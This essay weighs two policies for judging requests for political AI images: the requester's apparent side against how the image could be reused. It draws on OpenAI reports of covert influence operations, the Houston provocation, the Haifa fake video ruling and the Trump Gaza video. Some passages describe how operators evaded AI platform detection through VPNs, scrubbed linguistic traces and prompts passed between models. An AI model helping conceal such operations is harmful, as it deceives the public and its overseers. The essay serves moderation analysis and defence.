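# Judging requests for political images by the requester's apparent side or by how the image could be reused

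## The two ways to judge a request for a political image

AI image generators make pictures from written descriptions, and the newest make pictures that many people would take for photographs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone. Some requests are for pictures of wars, protests, politicians or hated groups, and the wording often suggests which side the requester is on. The companies that run the generators refuse some of these requests. They can judge a request by what it suggests about the requester's loyalties and plans, or by what people could do with the picture.

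Suppose two people ask the same image generator for a photorealistic picture of soldiers from an army now at war, in their real uniforms, standing over dead civilians in a street. The first, the mourner, writes that she is grieving for the victims and wants the world to see what the army did to them. The second, the admirer, writes that the army is finally doing what it should have done years ago and that he wants a picture to honour it. If the generator produces both pictures, they will be the same apart from small random differences between runs. The scene never took place, even if the army has killed civilians in other streets.

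The example holds the picture fixed so that only the requester varies. In practice, an admiring request may well produce prouder soldiers and better light, and a check on the finished picture could then detect the difference.

### The stance rule

A requester's *apparent side* is the political position a system would infer from the request, the conversation or the account behind it. A *stance rule* grants or refuses a request partly according to that apparent side. In the case of the soldiers, it would most likely grant the mourner's request and refuse the admirer's. But the definition doesn't specify which side to favor, so a company nervous about anti-war activists could refuse the mourner and grant the admirer's request instead.

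The best short argument for a stance rule is that intentions matter and the requester can use the image before anyone else can. Someone who praises a massacre in the request will probably praise it when posting the image. *Direct misuse* is harmful use of an image by the person who asked for it, and it seems odd to estimate its likelihood while ignoring what that person has just written.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models, gives weight to a requester's intentions. Under it, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who wants the knife in order to kill a sister. Claude usually cannot check what people write about themselves, but Anthropic argues that unverified reasons still make a harmful reading of a request more or less likely, and that people who lie to get help take on part of the responsibility for what follows.

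The user with the knife has said they intend to commit a crime, but the admirer of the soldiers has only expressed a repellent opinion. A system that applies a stance rule has to infer a plan from that opinion, a step the knife case doesn't require.

### The reuse rule

Under a *reuse rule*, a system judges the requested image by what anyone who obtained it, including the requester, could foreseeably do with it. This covers *third-party reuse*, which is use of the image by someone other than the requester, often with a new caption or purpose. Much third-party reuse is *reframing*, in which someone changes the caption, source or setting without altering the picture, and so changes what viewers take it to show or support. For example, a line of praise under the mourner's picture would make it serve the admirer's purpose, while the name of a real town and yesterday's date would make it a false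 report.

The argument for this rule is that the file doesn't record who asked for it or why. Pictures from the large companies do carry *provenance data*, information attached to or hidden in a file that records how it was made. Two common forms are C2PA metadata, which follows an open standard for recording a file's origin and history, and SynthID, an invisible watermark in the picture itself. Neither would distinguish the mourner's file from the admirer's. OpenAI says on its help page that these signals contain no details of the user, the organisation or the prompt, and that its checking tool does not identify who created a picture or why, or confirm that the picture's present context is the right one. Taking a screenshot can also remove the metadata. As a small exception, people who share a picture from ChatGPT can choose to include the prompt, a feature announced in OpenAI's *Introducing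 ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), but anyone who reposts the picture can leave the prompt out.

Looking more closely at the picture does not help much either. In *Memory as a Freeze-Frame*, Susan Sontag (2004) discussed a press photograph from the war in Bosnia in which a soldier is about to kick a woman lying on the pavement between two other bodies. She disagreed with a newspaper correspondent who had written that the image was all anyone needed to know. The town and month came from the photographer's identification, and nothing in the frame established that the woman was Muslim; viewers had to infer it from what they knew of the war. A generated image depends even more on its caption, because there is no photographer to ask.

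One objection to the reuse rule is that it makes the mourner answer for what strangers do, even though someone who steals her picture and lies about it is the one lying. Anthropic draws a similar distinction when it treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that occur through the free actions of a third party. For example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who taught a class to the burglar. A defender of the reuse rule can accept that the thief is more to blame. But the generator still has to estimate how much harm the picture is likely to lead to, and blaming the right person afterwards doesn't reduce that harm. The objection does show that the rule burdens the mourner because of other people's conduct, so the rule has to do enough good to justify that burden.

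Anthropic also suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and picking the reply that works best across all of them. Each answer then works more like a policy than a single choice, and some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would do harm. This exercise only partly matches the reuse rule. The 1,000 people who would write the mourner's message are a different group from the 1,000 who would write the admirer's, so the reply can still depend heavily on the requester's apparent side. A reuse rule also counts people who never sent a message but came across the picture.

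OpenAI has tried something similar with text. It had trained its o3 model to comply or refuse according to the intent that a prompt implied, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, showed that this approach was fragile. They gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical figures for igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. o3 answered in full when the wording resembled an engineering exercise, but refused outright when it was slightly more suspicious. For GPT-5, they based the training on the answer instead of the prompt's implied intent. Each answer received a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward was *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe answer therefore received no reward however helpful it was, while a refusal that offered useful alternatives could still receive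 some. In a comparison that used the same architecture and amount of safety training, the new method made replies to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and openly malicious ones.

It is not clear how far this carries over to pictures. A text model can fall back on general advice. For the soldiers, the nearest equivalent is probably a drawing, or a photograph-like scene with no identifiable uniforms, which may not be what either person wanted. OpenAI also kept an exception for declared intent. If a user states a clear wish to do harm, the model should decline even when the information is general enough for the policy to allow it. So a company can judge outputs and still act on an announced plan. The remaining disagreement with the stance rule is about people like the admirer, who have only announced a side.

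### What the system knows when it decides

Both rules can use only what is available when the request is made, which includes the prompt, the conversation before it, any images the user has uploaded, and sometimes the account's history. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model checks the request before generation starts. A second model, trained to reason about the intent behind prompts, then checks the text and images going in and the finished picture before the user gets it. Account history comes up in the card under biological risks, where OpenAI suspends some accounts after ongoing patterns of misuse.

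That list doesn't include the caption, the audience or any later reposts, because none of them exists yet. For the soldiers, these are most of what matters. The mourner might send the picture to forty friends with "AI illustration" written across the bottom, or post it without a label in a large channel whose members live a few miles from the front. Her prompt and the sincerity of her grief could be the same in both cases.

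She might also have invented her grief. She could belong to a *covert influence operation*, an organised effort to sway public debate by people who hide who they are, and write whatever gets her the picture. A stance rule relies on a prediction about the requester from little evidence, while a reuse rule requires predicting what many unknown people would do with the image.

### Four harms

"Harm" covers several different things here, and apparent side does not bear on all of them equally.

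The most obvious misuse is deceiving viewers about an event. The picture of the soldiers looks like a record of a killing, and people who believe it will be misled about an ongoing war. OpenAI warns that, without safeguards, its own model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) of real people, places or events. A system can learn little from the requester's sympathies about whether the picture would convince anyone. If anything, the mourner has more reason than the admirer to want people to believe it.

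Inciting hatred or violence is different, because even a cartoon can do that without fooling anybody. The picture of the soldiers could stir up hatred of the army's nation or, with the admirer's caption, contempt for the people the army is killing. Solomon, in *Visual Images*, quotes Sontag on the "opposing responses" that photographs of an atrocity can provoke, including "A call for peace" and "A cry for revenge". The side of whoever posts the picture probably matters a good deal here, since that person chooses the words that go with it.

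The image could also defame a real person. The soldiers in the basic example are nobody in particular, but if the requester names a real commander or uploads a photograph of a real conscript's face, the image accuses that person of murder. The harm depends mostly on whether viewers can recognise the person, which a system can at least try to check. A requester's sympathy for the victims doesn't rule out this harm, because someone who is grieving may have a particular person in mind to accuse.

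The last harm is to real evidence unrelated to the generated picture. Suppose journalists show that the soldiers are fake. The army's spokesman can then cite that fake to cast doubt on any genuine photograph of a killing. This is an example of the *liar's dividend*, the advantage a guilty party gains when the existence of fakes makes real evidence easier to dismiss. A picture made out of pity can add to this advantage as easily as one made out of malice.

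### Actors, behaviour and content

People who study online deception had a version of this argument before image generators worked well. In *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, François (2019) divided deceptive campaigns on social media into three parts. *Actors* are the people behind a campaign, who knowingly deceive and hide their identity and intent. *Behaviour* is the techniques they use to make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts and paid engagement. *Content* is the text, pictures and video in the posts, which everyone can see.

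The stance rule belongs with actors, but the fit is a little awkward because François's scheme defines manipulative actors by knowing, covert deception, and many people with ugly politics are entirely open about their views. François also describes detection as a cat-and-mouse game, rooted in cybersecurity, in which investigators identify the actors while the actors get better at avoiding notice. Someone applying a stance rule has much less evidence than those investigators, often a few sentences that the requester chose.

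The reuse rule is mainly a rule about content, though it also depends on a guess about how other people will behave. It has the advantage François saw in content, that anyone can inspect it, whereas an outside observer struggles to trace a message to a hidden actor. It also has a similar drawback. François warned that governments risk eroding freedom of expression when they regulate deception through content, because they struggle to define "harmful" and because human rights law protects much of the content they want to restrict. For an image generator, the corresponding worry is *over-refusal*, the refusal of requests that would have done no harm; the mourner, for example, may be making a poster for a vigil.

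There is some dispute over how far François meant to steer people away from content. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Disinformation ABC, Other Strategies Address Malevolent Speech Online* summarises the paper as suggesting that policy makers focus on actors and behaviour rather than content. François's own recommendations are milder. François argues that regulators exaggerate the role of content, but also that all three dimensions matter and that a policy built around one type of remedy is insufficient. An image generator would struggle to follow either version of the advice, because most of the behaviour happens on other companies' platforms after the image has left the generator. Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* adds two letters to the scheme, D for degree and E for effect. These cover roughly how far the material spreads and what it brings about, neither of which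 is known when a generator's response to a request is decided.

The stance rule also burdens speech, because it gives people different service for different opinions. Researchers can look for this with a *paired-prompt test*, in which they send a model the same request twice, swapping only the political side, and compare the answers. If the mourner gets her picture and the admirer gets a refusal, that is evidence that apparent side affected the decision, though the test cannot show whether it should have.

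## Requesters who feign a side or have none

People who run covert influence operations write in other people's voices as a job, and OpenAI has published a series of cases in which they used ChatGPT to do it, sometimes to make pictures as well as text. Other people who spread political images seem to have no political motive and to want views or money.

### Veterans who did not exist

OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in China and that the company banned after a lead from Meta. The operators mostly asked for short social media comments about American tariffs, some supporting them and some attacking them. They often generated material for opposing sides in a single session. OpenAI concluded that they probably wanted to exploit existing divisions rather than promote an ideology.

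They also asked for stylised logos, which they used as profile pictures for invented people, in particular US veterans critical of the current administration. One logo, for "Veterans for Justice", appeared on a Bluesky account that posted the network's text.

The operators requested tariff comments both for and against, so whichever side a stance rule disfavoured, they would still have received the comments for the other. The logo is harder for both rules because the deception lay in the invented veteran behind it, which nobody could have detected from the picture. A real veterans' group might send exactly the same request, so the requester's apparent side would not have exposed the deception. A reuse rule would also have allowed the logo, because a stranger can do very little harm with a generic badge.

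OpenAI's full June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes another network of probable Chinese origin, *Sneer Review*. Like Uncle Spam, it argued both sides of an issue, generating some comments that praised the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and others that criticised it.

### Comic strips and cartoons

A year later the pictures had become more political. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of the first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", asked for comic strips about a power grid operator's capacity auctions, using reporting from a legitimate regional newspaper. The message was that data centres and AI were driving up electricity demand and that ordinary households were paying for it. The operators posted the images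 on X beside links to real news stories. They also had ChatGPT add text to generic pictures of the electricity market to make them seem to show ordinary people subsidising AI.

The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced political cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy. The operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out China and its leader, Xi Jinping.

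Each of these pictures could have come from a sincere American critic. Many Americans worry about their electricity bills, and a cartoonist in Ohio who disliked the tariffs would probably draw Trump and not think of drawing Xi. OpenAI itself called the debate legitimate and said the operators were exploiting existing concerns. The company also has an interest in the debate, since it needs data centres and believes accounts linked to "Tech and Tariffs" were spreading false claims about ChatGPT. If a company in that position adopted a stance rule, it might well start treating criticism of data centres as a warning sign.

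OpenAI's evidence against the operators was of another sort:

- In both campaigns they wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, and the data centre group asked for replies in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds.
- They connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from China.
- The tariff group ordered comments in bulk, giving the quantity, a short character limit and a colloquial tone.
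- Both groups used ChatGPT to edit their work reports. The data centre group's reports covered backup accounts, believable "daily life" personas and ways to keep Facebook from noticing the coordination.
- One user in the tariff group called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform, and told ChatGPT to write material that would benefit China.

These clues don't include the opinion expressed in the comic strips or cartoons. OpenAI doesn't say which clue came first, so some may have confirmed a suspicion rather than raised it.

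The "water army" remark complicates the case against the stance rule, because that user had a side and had told ChatGPT what it was. A system that inferred the apparent side from the cartoon request alone would have identified the user as an American critic of Trump, while one that read the whole account would have identified someone working for Beijing, which was probably right. The operators faked a side for the public but did not bother to do so with the chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the same behavior: the operators told ChatGPT, in Russian, to remove any linguistic hint that they were Russian.

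Apparent side can therefore be more useful when a system has a long account history than when it has one request. But the useful part of that history was mostly evidence that the requester was doing a job. Uncle Spam's history would have shown that work even without a consistent opinion.

ChatGPT did refuse one request from the data centre group, for inflammatory personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. A model can refuse a request like that without working out who is asking.

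### How far the operations got

OpenAI rates the reach of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who has since become a principal investigator at OpenAI, proposed it in *The Breakout Scale* as a way to compare operations while they are still running, using data other researchers can check. The scale has six categories, based on how many platforms and communities an operation reaches and whether anyone outside social media picks it up.

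OpenAI's ratings include four operations not yet described here. In "High Five", a marketing company in the Philippines flooded comment sections with praise for President Marcos. Iranian operators probably ran "Storm-2035", which posted on X through accounts posing as residents of several Western countries and Venezuela. A Russian campaign promoted a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. "Sponsored Discontent", a campaign of likely Chinese origin, placed articles in Latin American news outlets.

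| Category | What the operation reaches | OpenAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Tech and Tariffs; Storm-2035 |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Uncle Spam; High Five |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (low end); Sneer Review (low end, if its engagement was real) |
| Four | Mainstream media | Sponsored Discontent |
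| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people, who amplify it | None of these |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action; also any operation that calls for violence | None of these |

OpenAI did not give the data centre campaign its own category, but found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity. Most of Uncle Spam's posts on X drew few or no likes or reposts. The doubt about Sneer Review arises because its operators produced much of the engagement themselves. They generated 220 comments for one TikTok video that smeared a Pakistani activist, and the video displayed 199 comments.

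These ratings offer a partial defense of the stance rule. If operators who feign a side reach almost nobody, they do little harm by fooling the rule. Nimmo made a similar point about AI in general. He told reporters in 2025 that the operations had not usually gained engagement by using AI, according to an NPR story carried by GBH, the Boston public broadcaster.

OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes long Spanish-language articles that criticised both main American parties and ran in newspapers in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador. The operators seem to have paid for at least some of the space. OpenAI rated the operation Category Four because those newspapers have many readers, although it could not measure how many people read the articles. The articles were text, so they are little evidence about pictures.

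The scale also measures spread, not harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works badly for operations that don't need a large audience, such as those that build relationships inside a community. A picture sent to one armed group's private channel could get someone killed even if it stayed in Category One.

### Both sides of the street in Houston

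In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online, feigned both sides of a dispute without needing an image generator. Its Facebook page "Heart of Texas" called a protest against Islam outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston, and another of its pages, "United Muslims of America", called people to the same place at the same time to "save Islamic knowledge". Nearly 15,000 people saw advertisements for the events, and on 21 May followers of the two groups faced each other in the street, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Senator Richard Burr, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, put the cost to Russia at about $200, Business Insider reported.

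On a literal reading of Nimmo's definitions, a crowd in the street probably counts as the "concrete action" that puts an operation in Category Six. Drawing this crowd took two Facebook pages and very little money.

If the agency had asked one of today's image generators for two posters, a generator following a stance rule might have refused the anti-Muslim one and made the other. Under a reuse rule, it would probably have done the same, since there is little harm in a poster inviting people to support an Islamic library. Neither rule would have identified the friendly poster as half of a provocation, because that required noticing that the same customer was ordering both.

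Arif, Stewart and Starbird (*Acting the Part*, 2018) found the same pattern by accident. They had collected tweets from 2016 that mentioned shootings along with Black Lives Matter or the rival slogans Blue Lives Matter and All Lives Matter, and had already published a study of how activists argued about them. Then Twitter gave Congress a list of 2,752 accounts it had linked to the Internet Research Agency, and the researchers recognised some of the names.

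A map of who had retweeted whom among 22,020 accounts placed over nine-tenths of them in two clusters, one broadly left-leaning and supportive of Black Lives Matter, the other broadly right-leaning and opposed. Of the accounts on Twitter's list, 29 were substantially present in the map, 22 in the left-leaning cluster and 7 in the right-leaning one. Many of the 22 used photographs of African Americans and gave hometowns such as Chicago, while the 7 tended to present themselves as white Southerners who liked guns. Two of the invented left-wing accounts were among the ten most retweeted in their cluster.

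Arif and colleagues warned readers not to draw conclusions from the ratio of 22 to 7. Their sample of tweets was incomplete, Twitter later identified more accounts without releasing the names, and at least one account on the original list turned out to have no connection to the agency. These problems don't change the finding that the agency had accounts on both sides. Its posts very rarely spread from one cluster to the other, so an ordinary user would have seen only accounts that looked like committed allies.

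The agency had preferences even though its operators posed as both sides. The Senate Intelligence Committee quoted Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, who could see the operators tweet from left-wing accounts in one hour and right-wing accounts in the next. The committee also found that Hillary Clinton was the only presidential candidate whom the agency's accounts always treated negatively, whichever side they claimed to be on. The left-wing accounts promoted Bernie Sanders or Jill Stein, and some messages aimed at Black Americans told them not to vote at all. In that case, the apparent side was misleading, because a system that believed a left-wing persona would have inferred the opposite of the operator's purpose.

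### What X began to display

Company investigations uncovered most of these cases. In November 2025, X also gave the public some information about accounts by introducing a panel called "About this account". According to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, the panel shows the country where an account is based, how often its username has changed and how it connects to X, for instance through a particular country's app store.

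Users soon found that vocal accounts claiming to belong to American patriots were posting from other countries. NPR's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) mentions @MAGANationX, a "Patriot Voice for We The People", which X placed in Eastern Europe, and @American, which it placed in Pakistan. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, an Ivanka Trump fan account with more than a million followers was in Nigeria, though its owner had claimed to have voted in the 2024 election. The same article described supposed Scots who posted almost entirely in favour of Scottish independence and connected to X from Iran. Earlier that year, OpenAI had banned the Storm-2035 operators for using Persian prompts to generate similar posts, though that doesn't show that the accounts were the same.

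Fortune (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a firm that tracks online misinformation, also found popular "American" accounts in Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa that were leading spreaders of misleading claims about US politics.

A location label is weaker evidence than it looks. Americans live abroad, and people use VPNs. NPR also noted apparent inconsistencies, including a self-described journalist in Gaza whom X placed in another country. A foreign location doesn't reveal a motive either. Axios notes in *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S.* (2025) that these accounts might be seeking money from X's revenue sharing, which pays large creators. If so, somebody in Lagos or Skopje who writes as a Trump supporter might have no commitment to Trump.

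### Fake footage of Haifa

The clearest case of a publisher with no visible side comes from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. On 15 June, two days into the fighting, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a video of wrecked buildings and smoke with the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The page claimed to be a news source, but the video was AI-generated and the person posting it was in the Philippines. The video received more than 700,000 views. The page was eligible for Meta's Stars programme, which lets creators earn money.

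The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about what stays on its platforms. In its March 2026 decision *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, the Board didn't identify any political cause behind the page that posted the video. The caption strung together headline phrases about the conflict, world leaders and wildfires, with no clear narrative. The video exaggerated an Iranian attack, so a supporter of Iran might have enjoyed it, but a supporter of Israel could have shared it as proof of what Israelis were suffering.

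It isn't known who asked an AI system for the footage. The video closely resembled one that had first appeared on TikTok, so the page may have copied it. The original prompt might have been no more political than "aerial view of a bombed coastal city, smoke, news footage". A request like that reveals no political side for a stance rule to judge. Under a reuse rule, the system would at least consider the relevant question of whether people could mistake the result for a live report from a real war.

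The Board considered three ways Meta could have responded. The most drastic was to remove the video. Meta's misinformation policy allows removal when a post is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm, and the Board agreed with Meta that the video did not meet that standard. The video probably added to the distress of people it fooled, but the Board saw no sign that such fakes had led to violence between communities in Israel or that this one would influence the Israeli government's response. The Board also held to its earlier position that misleading people is not, by itself, a legitimate reason to restrict expression.

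The Board overruled Meta on labelling. It found that the video qualified for Meta's "High Risk AI" label, which is for realistic AI-made content that is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important. The page was posing as a news outlet, missiles had been falling on Haifa at about that time, and civilians needed reliable information. A label would have warned viewers while restricting speech much less than removal would. Some members thought a label too weak unless Meta also reduced the video's reach, because a label alone leaves a post in people's recommendations.

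This reasoning does not depend on which side the page was on. Meta itself had decided that, by the time its staff looked at the video, too much time had passed for a label to matter.

The Board also criticized Meta's handling of the accounts behind the page. When the Board asked who was behind it, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts. One misrepresented its owner's identity, another belonged to the same person or entity as a disabled account, and the third had been used to inflate engagement deceptively. Disabling them also removed the page and the video. The Board concluded that accurate enforcement of these account rules could have prevented the harm, whereas it called measures applied to individual posts "prone to a high failure rate".

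The case record supports this. Six users reported the video, but Meta's automated systems did not send it to a human reviewer. A classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. Meta could automatically apply its ordinary AI label only to still images. For video, it relied on users to disclose AI use, which a page pretending to be a news outlet was very unlikely to do. Closing the accounts would have made all of these steps unnecessary.

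But it would have dealt with only one page. Weeks later, the Board found other versions of the video on Meta's platforms, all unlabelled. Enforcement against accounts stops a repeat offender, but other people's accounts keep spreading the file. Khaled Mansour, who co-chairs the Board, wrote in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that war fakes both serve the warring parties' propaganda and earn money for individual creators. He also reported that Meta was still assessing whether it could use the high-risk labels more often.

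Some operators take whichever side a client pays them to take. OpenAI thought the mix of political comments and ordinary marketing copy in High Five was consistent with a PR firm serving several customers. The people behind the data centre comics were probably staff at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They may have had their own views about American electricity prices, but nobody could have inferred those views from the pictures.

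### Watching accounts instead of opinions

A company that runs an image generator can't inspect someone's Facebook page the way Meta can, but it can watch its own accounts for signs of organised deception. François called this kind of evidence behaviour, as opposed to actors or content, and it fits neither the stance rule nor the reuse rule. In OpenAI's cases, judging by behaviour seems to have worked better than judging by opinion would have.

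Some signs of bad faith are much stronger than others. Work reports about evading detection are close to a confession. Writing in Chinese through a VPN is weaker evidence, because a dissident hiding from the authorities who employ the operators might do the same. When X began displaying users' locations, Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warned of privacy violations and of governments pursuing critics abroad. A generator that treated language or location as proof of bad faith would harm immigrants and exiles most. Even writing for both sides in one session can be innocent, as when a teacher prepares a classroom debate or a researcher runs a paired-prompt test.

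Evidence of this kind also takes time to build up. A new account has almost no behaviour to judge when it asks for its first pictures, so it gets them. Banned operators also come back. OpenAI believes the people behind High Five tried several times to return, and the Storm-2035 case involved operators OpenAI had already banned once.

### The operations nobody caught

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who failed to stay hidden, which is a weakness. Careless operators leave traces such as prompts in Persian and performance reviews pasted into a chatbot. Someone who writes fluent English, connects from an American address, requests one picture at a time and does the paperwork elsewhere would show few of the signs on OpenAI's list.

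Each company also sees only part of the work. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI reported that more operators appeared to be using several companies' models. One operation, likely Russian in origin, used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other models. Another company's video generator would then have received a polished prompt without the conversation that produced it.

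This gap in the evidence counts against relying on account behaviour, since the known signs may catch only careless operators. But it doesn't support the stance rule either, because an operator careful enough to avoid those signs could presumably also write a convincing sentence about grief.

A defender of the stance rule can still reply that most people who ask for political pictures mean what they write, which is almost certainly true. People make billions of images a week with OpenAI's tools, while the company's reports describe a few clusters of accounts. It may be sensible to design the rule for the sincere majority and leave the operators to investigators, especially while most operators reach few people. The usefulness of judging by apparent side then depends partly on the share of operators among requesters and partly on how often sincere people on each side misuse the images they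 get.

Requesters may not stay as sincere as they are today, however. The operators in OpenAI's reports could be frank with ChatGPT because, as far as anyone can tell, their opinions did not affect which pictures it gave them. If a generator began to give the mourner a picture it refused the admirer, anyone who wanted that picture would have a reason to write as a mourner, which would take only one sentence.

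## How an image changes sides after it is posted

Correctly identifying a requester's politics may not be enough to predict how an image will be used, because other people can repost it for their own purposes.

People who repost a picture usually copy only the file, so the maker's name, the caption and any note about AI often stay with the original post. The picture also leaves behind its first audience, who may have known the maker well enough to recognise a joke. New viewers see the picture, perhaps cropped or blurrier, with whatever caption the new poster has written. They also see who reposted it, which can change how they read the picture even without a caption.

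### Trump Gaza

On 4 February 2025, President Trump suggested moving the Palestinians out of Gaza and turning it into the "Riviera of the Middle East". Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, who are from Israel and co-founded a production company in Los Angeles, were testing an AI video program called Arcana and needed a subject. They gave themselves eight hours to make a video. Vromen told NBC News that the idea was "how Trump wants to turn Gaza into Vegas", according to NBC10 Boston's *'Trump Gaza' AI video creators*.

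They finished the video on 6 February. In it, children run out of the rubble into a beach resort called "Trump Gaza". Bearded men dance in bikinis, Elon Musk eats pita, dollar bills rain down on Palestinian children, and Trump sunbathes with the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. A giant golden statue of Trump stands in the middle of the city.

Nolan's *Trump Gaza AI video creators* (2025) reports that Avital told the BBC the first viewers were close friends, who all understood the joke. Vromen then shared the video with his 138,000 Instagram followers, but took it down after about three hours because some brands had misunderstood it. On 7 February, a pro-Israel X account called "Nazi Hunters" posted it as the resort's "first official tourism promo", according to The Christian Post's *'Coming to set you free'*. That caption may have been a joke too. A few other pro-Israel accounts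 shared the video, but it attracted little notice for more than two weeks.

On 25 February, Trump posted it on Truth Social and Instagram without a caption. The makers said they did not know how he got it. Vromen had sent an early version to the actor Mel Gibson, whom Trump had named a special ambassador to Hollywood, but Gibson denied passing it on.

Trump added no words, but the plan was his, so viewers had good reason to take the video as an advertisement for it. Mohamed Abdelrahman, a 20-year-old in Gaza, told an NPR producer, "We won't be lured by a few statues and money," according to WHYY's *Trump’s social media video garners pushback from Arabs and Muslims in U.S*. Avital had thought the statue made Trump look like a dictator, and was amazed that he had shared the video.

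Trump's post had turned the video into material for his plan, but some of his own supporters disliked it too. Faye Nemer, who had voted for Trump and runs a chamber of commerce in Michigan for businesses with ties to the Middle East and North Africa, called the video offensive and asked him to remove it. His posts drew tens of thousands of comments, many calling it "disrespectful", and eWeek's *Trump-Shared AI Clip of Gaza Reimagined* described this as a backlash from his followers. The White House responded by defending the plan and calling Trump a visionary.

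Journalists had to guess where the video came from because the makers' names were gone. eWeek wrote that it was unclear who had created it. The Christian Post headed its passage on "Nazi Hunters" with the words "AI clip initially created by pro-Israel account", although according to the makers that account had only reposted their work. Anyone who relied on that heading would have misunderstood the video's purpose.

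Avital and Vromen, who made the video, saw Trump's plan differently, so Trump did not simply take over an attack on himself. Avital called the plan a "megalomaniac idea" in an interview with the Guardian that The Jerusalem Post summarised. Vromen considered it one of the few forward-thinking proposals for the region, and told NBC News that they had made the video with "mixed intentions", partly to react to astonishing news and partly because there might be "a vision behind it". Both men said they had never wanted to produce propaganda, and Vromen wished Trump had added some context.

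A stance rule could not have settled this request, because the video's makers were partly on both sides. A reuse rule would have been easier to apply, since the president or his supporters might foreseeably want to post a glossy film of his plan that shows him enjoying himself. It is much harder to decide whether that would be a good enough reason to refuse a piece of satire. Jonathan Yunger, the chief executive of the company behind Arcana, thought it was up to people what they did with such a video. In Reuters' *'Ban AI for political use,' says co-creator of Trump Gaza AI video*, Avital instead called for a ban on AI for political purposes, which would have stopped him from making the video.

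### The ruins of Tel Aviv

The Trump Gaza video was so absurd that few people would have mistaken it for real footage. In a second group of cases, people reposted openly artificial scenes as news.

In late May 2025, about two weeks before Israel and Iran went to war, an account called @3amelyonn posted AI videos of wrecked city buildings and a wrecked airport. *The First AI War*, an analysis by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, described it as an Arabic TikTok account that regularly makes "fantasy destruction" content. The British fact-checkers Full Fact traced the city video to 28 May, on TikTok and Instagram accounts with the same branding. Atkinson (2025), in *Social media bombarded by fake AI videos of Israel-Iran conflict*, dated the airport video to 27 May.

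The maker did not hide the use of AI. Factly's *AI-generated videos are being shared as real visuals* (2025) notes that the TikTok profile identified its owner as an AI video creator. The Instagram profile was less clear, since Atkinson gives its description as "resisting artificial intelligence". Both disclosures were on the profile pages, so a downloaded copy of the video would not have included them.

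After the war began, the Tehran Times, a newspaper affiliated with the Iranian state, posted the city video on X with the caption "#Breaking Doomsday in Tel Aviv". The post stayed up after Factnameh debunked it and X users attached a correction. Other Iranian outlets, including Fars News, published a compilation called "Tel Aviv Before and After the War with Iran", made almost entirely of AI-generated footage. Newschecker, an Indian fact-checking site, found that one post showing a supposedly destroyed Tel Aviv airport had 6.8 million views.

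Copying also hid or removed some of the visual evidence that the videos were fake. In the clearest version of the city video, two cars at a junction merge into one, but Full Fact found grainy copies in which such mistakes were hard to see. Another fake, of a missile hitting an apartment block, had the logo of Google's Veo video generator in the corner. Atkinson found copies with the logo cropped out.

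The city video probably did not change political sides. Nobody seems to have established what its maker thought about Israel, and Full Fact was still waiting for a reply when it published. An account that imagines Tel Aviv in ruins may well have had an audience that enjoyed the idea, and the Tehran Times may have appealed to the same people. If so, a stance rule against hostility to Israel might have stopped the video, provided the request revealed any hostility. The important change was that a fantasy became a news report. Even a maker who supported Iran could have objected to that, because the original post had not been a lie.

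An image can also come back in a later war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, according to The Algemeiner's *'Tel Aviv Destroyed'* (2026), the misinformation researcher Tal Hagin identified a video circulating as news that people had first shared in June 2025. On 3 March an X user posted another AI video under an Arabic caption meaning "Israel is burning now". In *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026*, Malashenko (2026) traced it to an account that had disclosed the use of AI.

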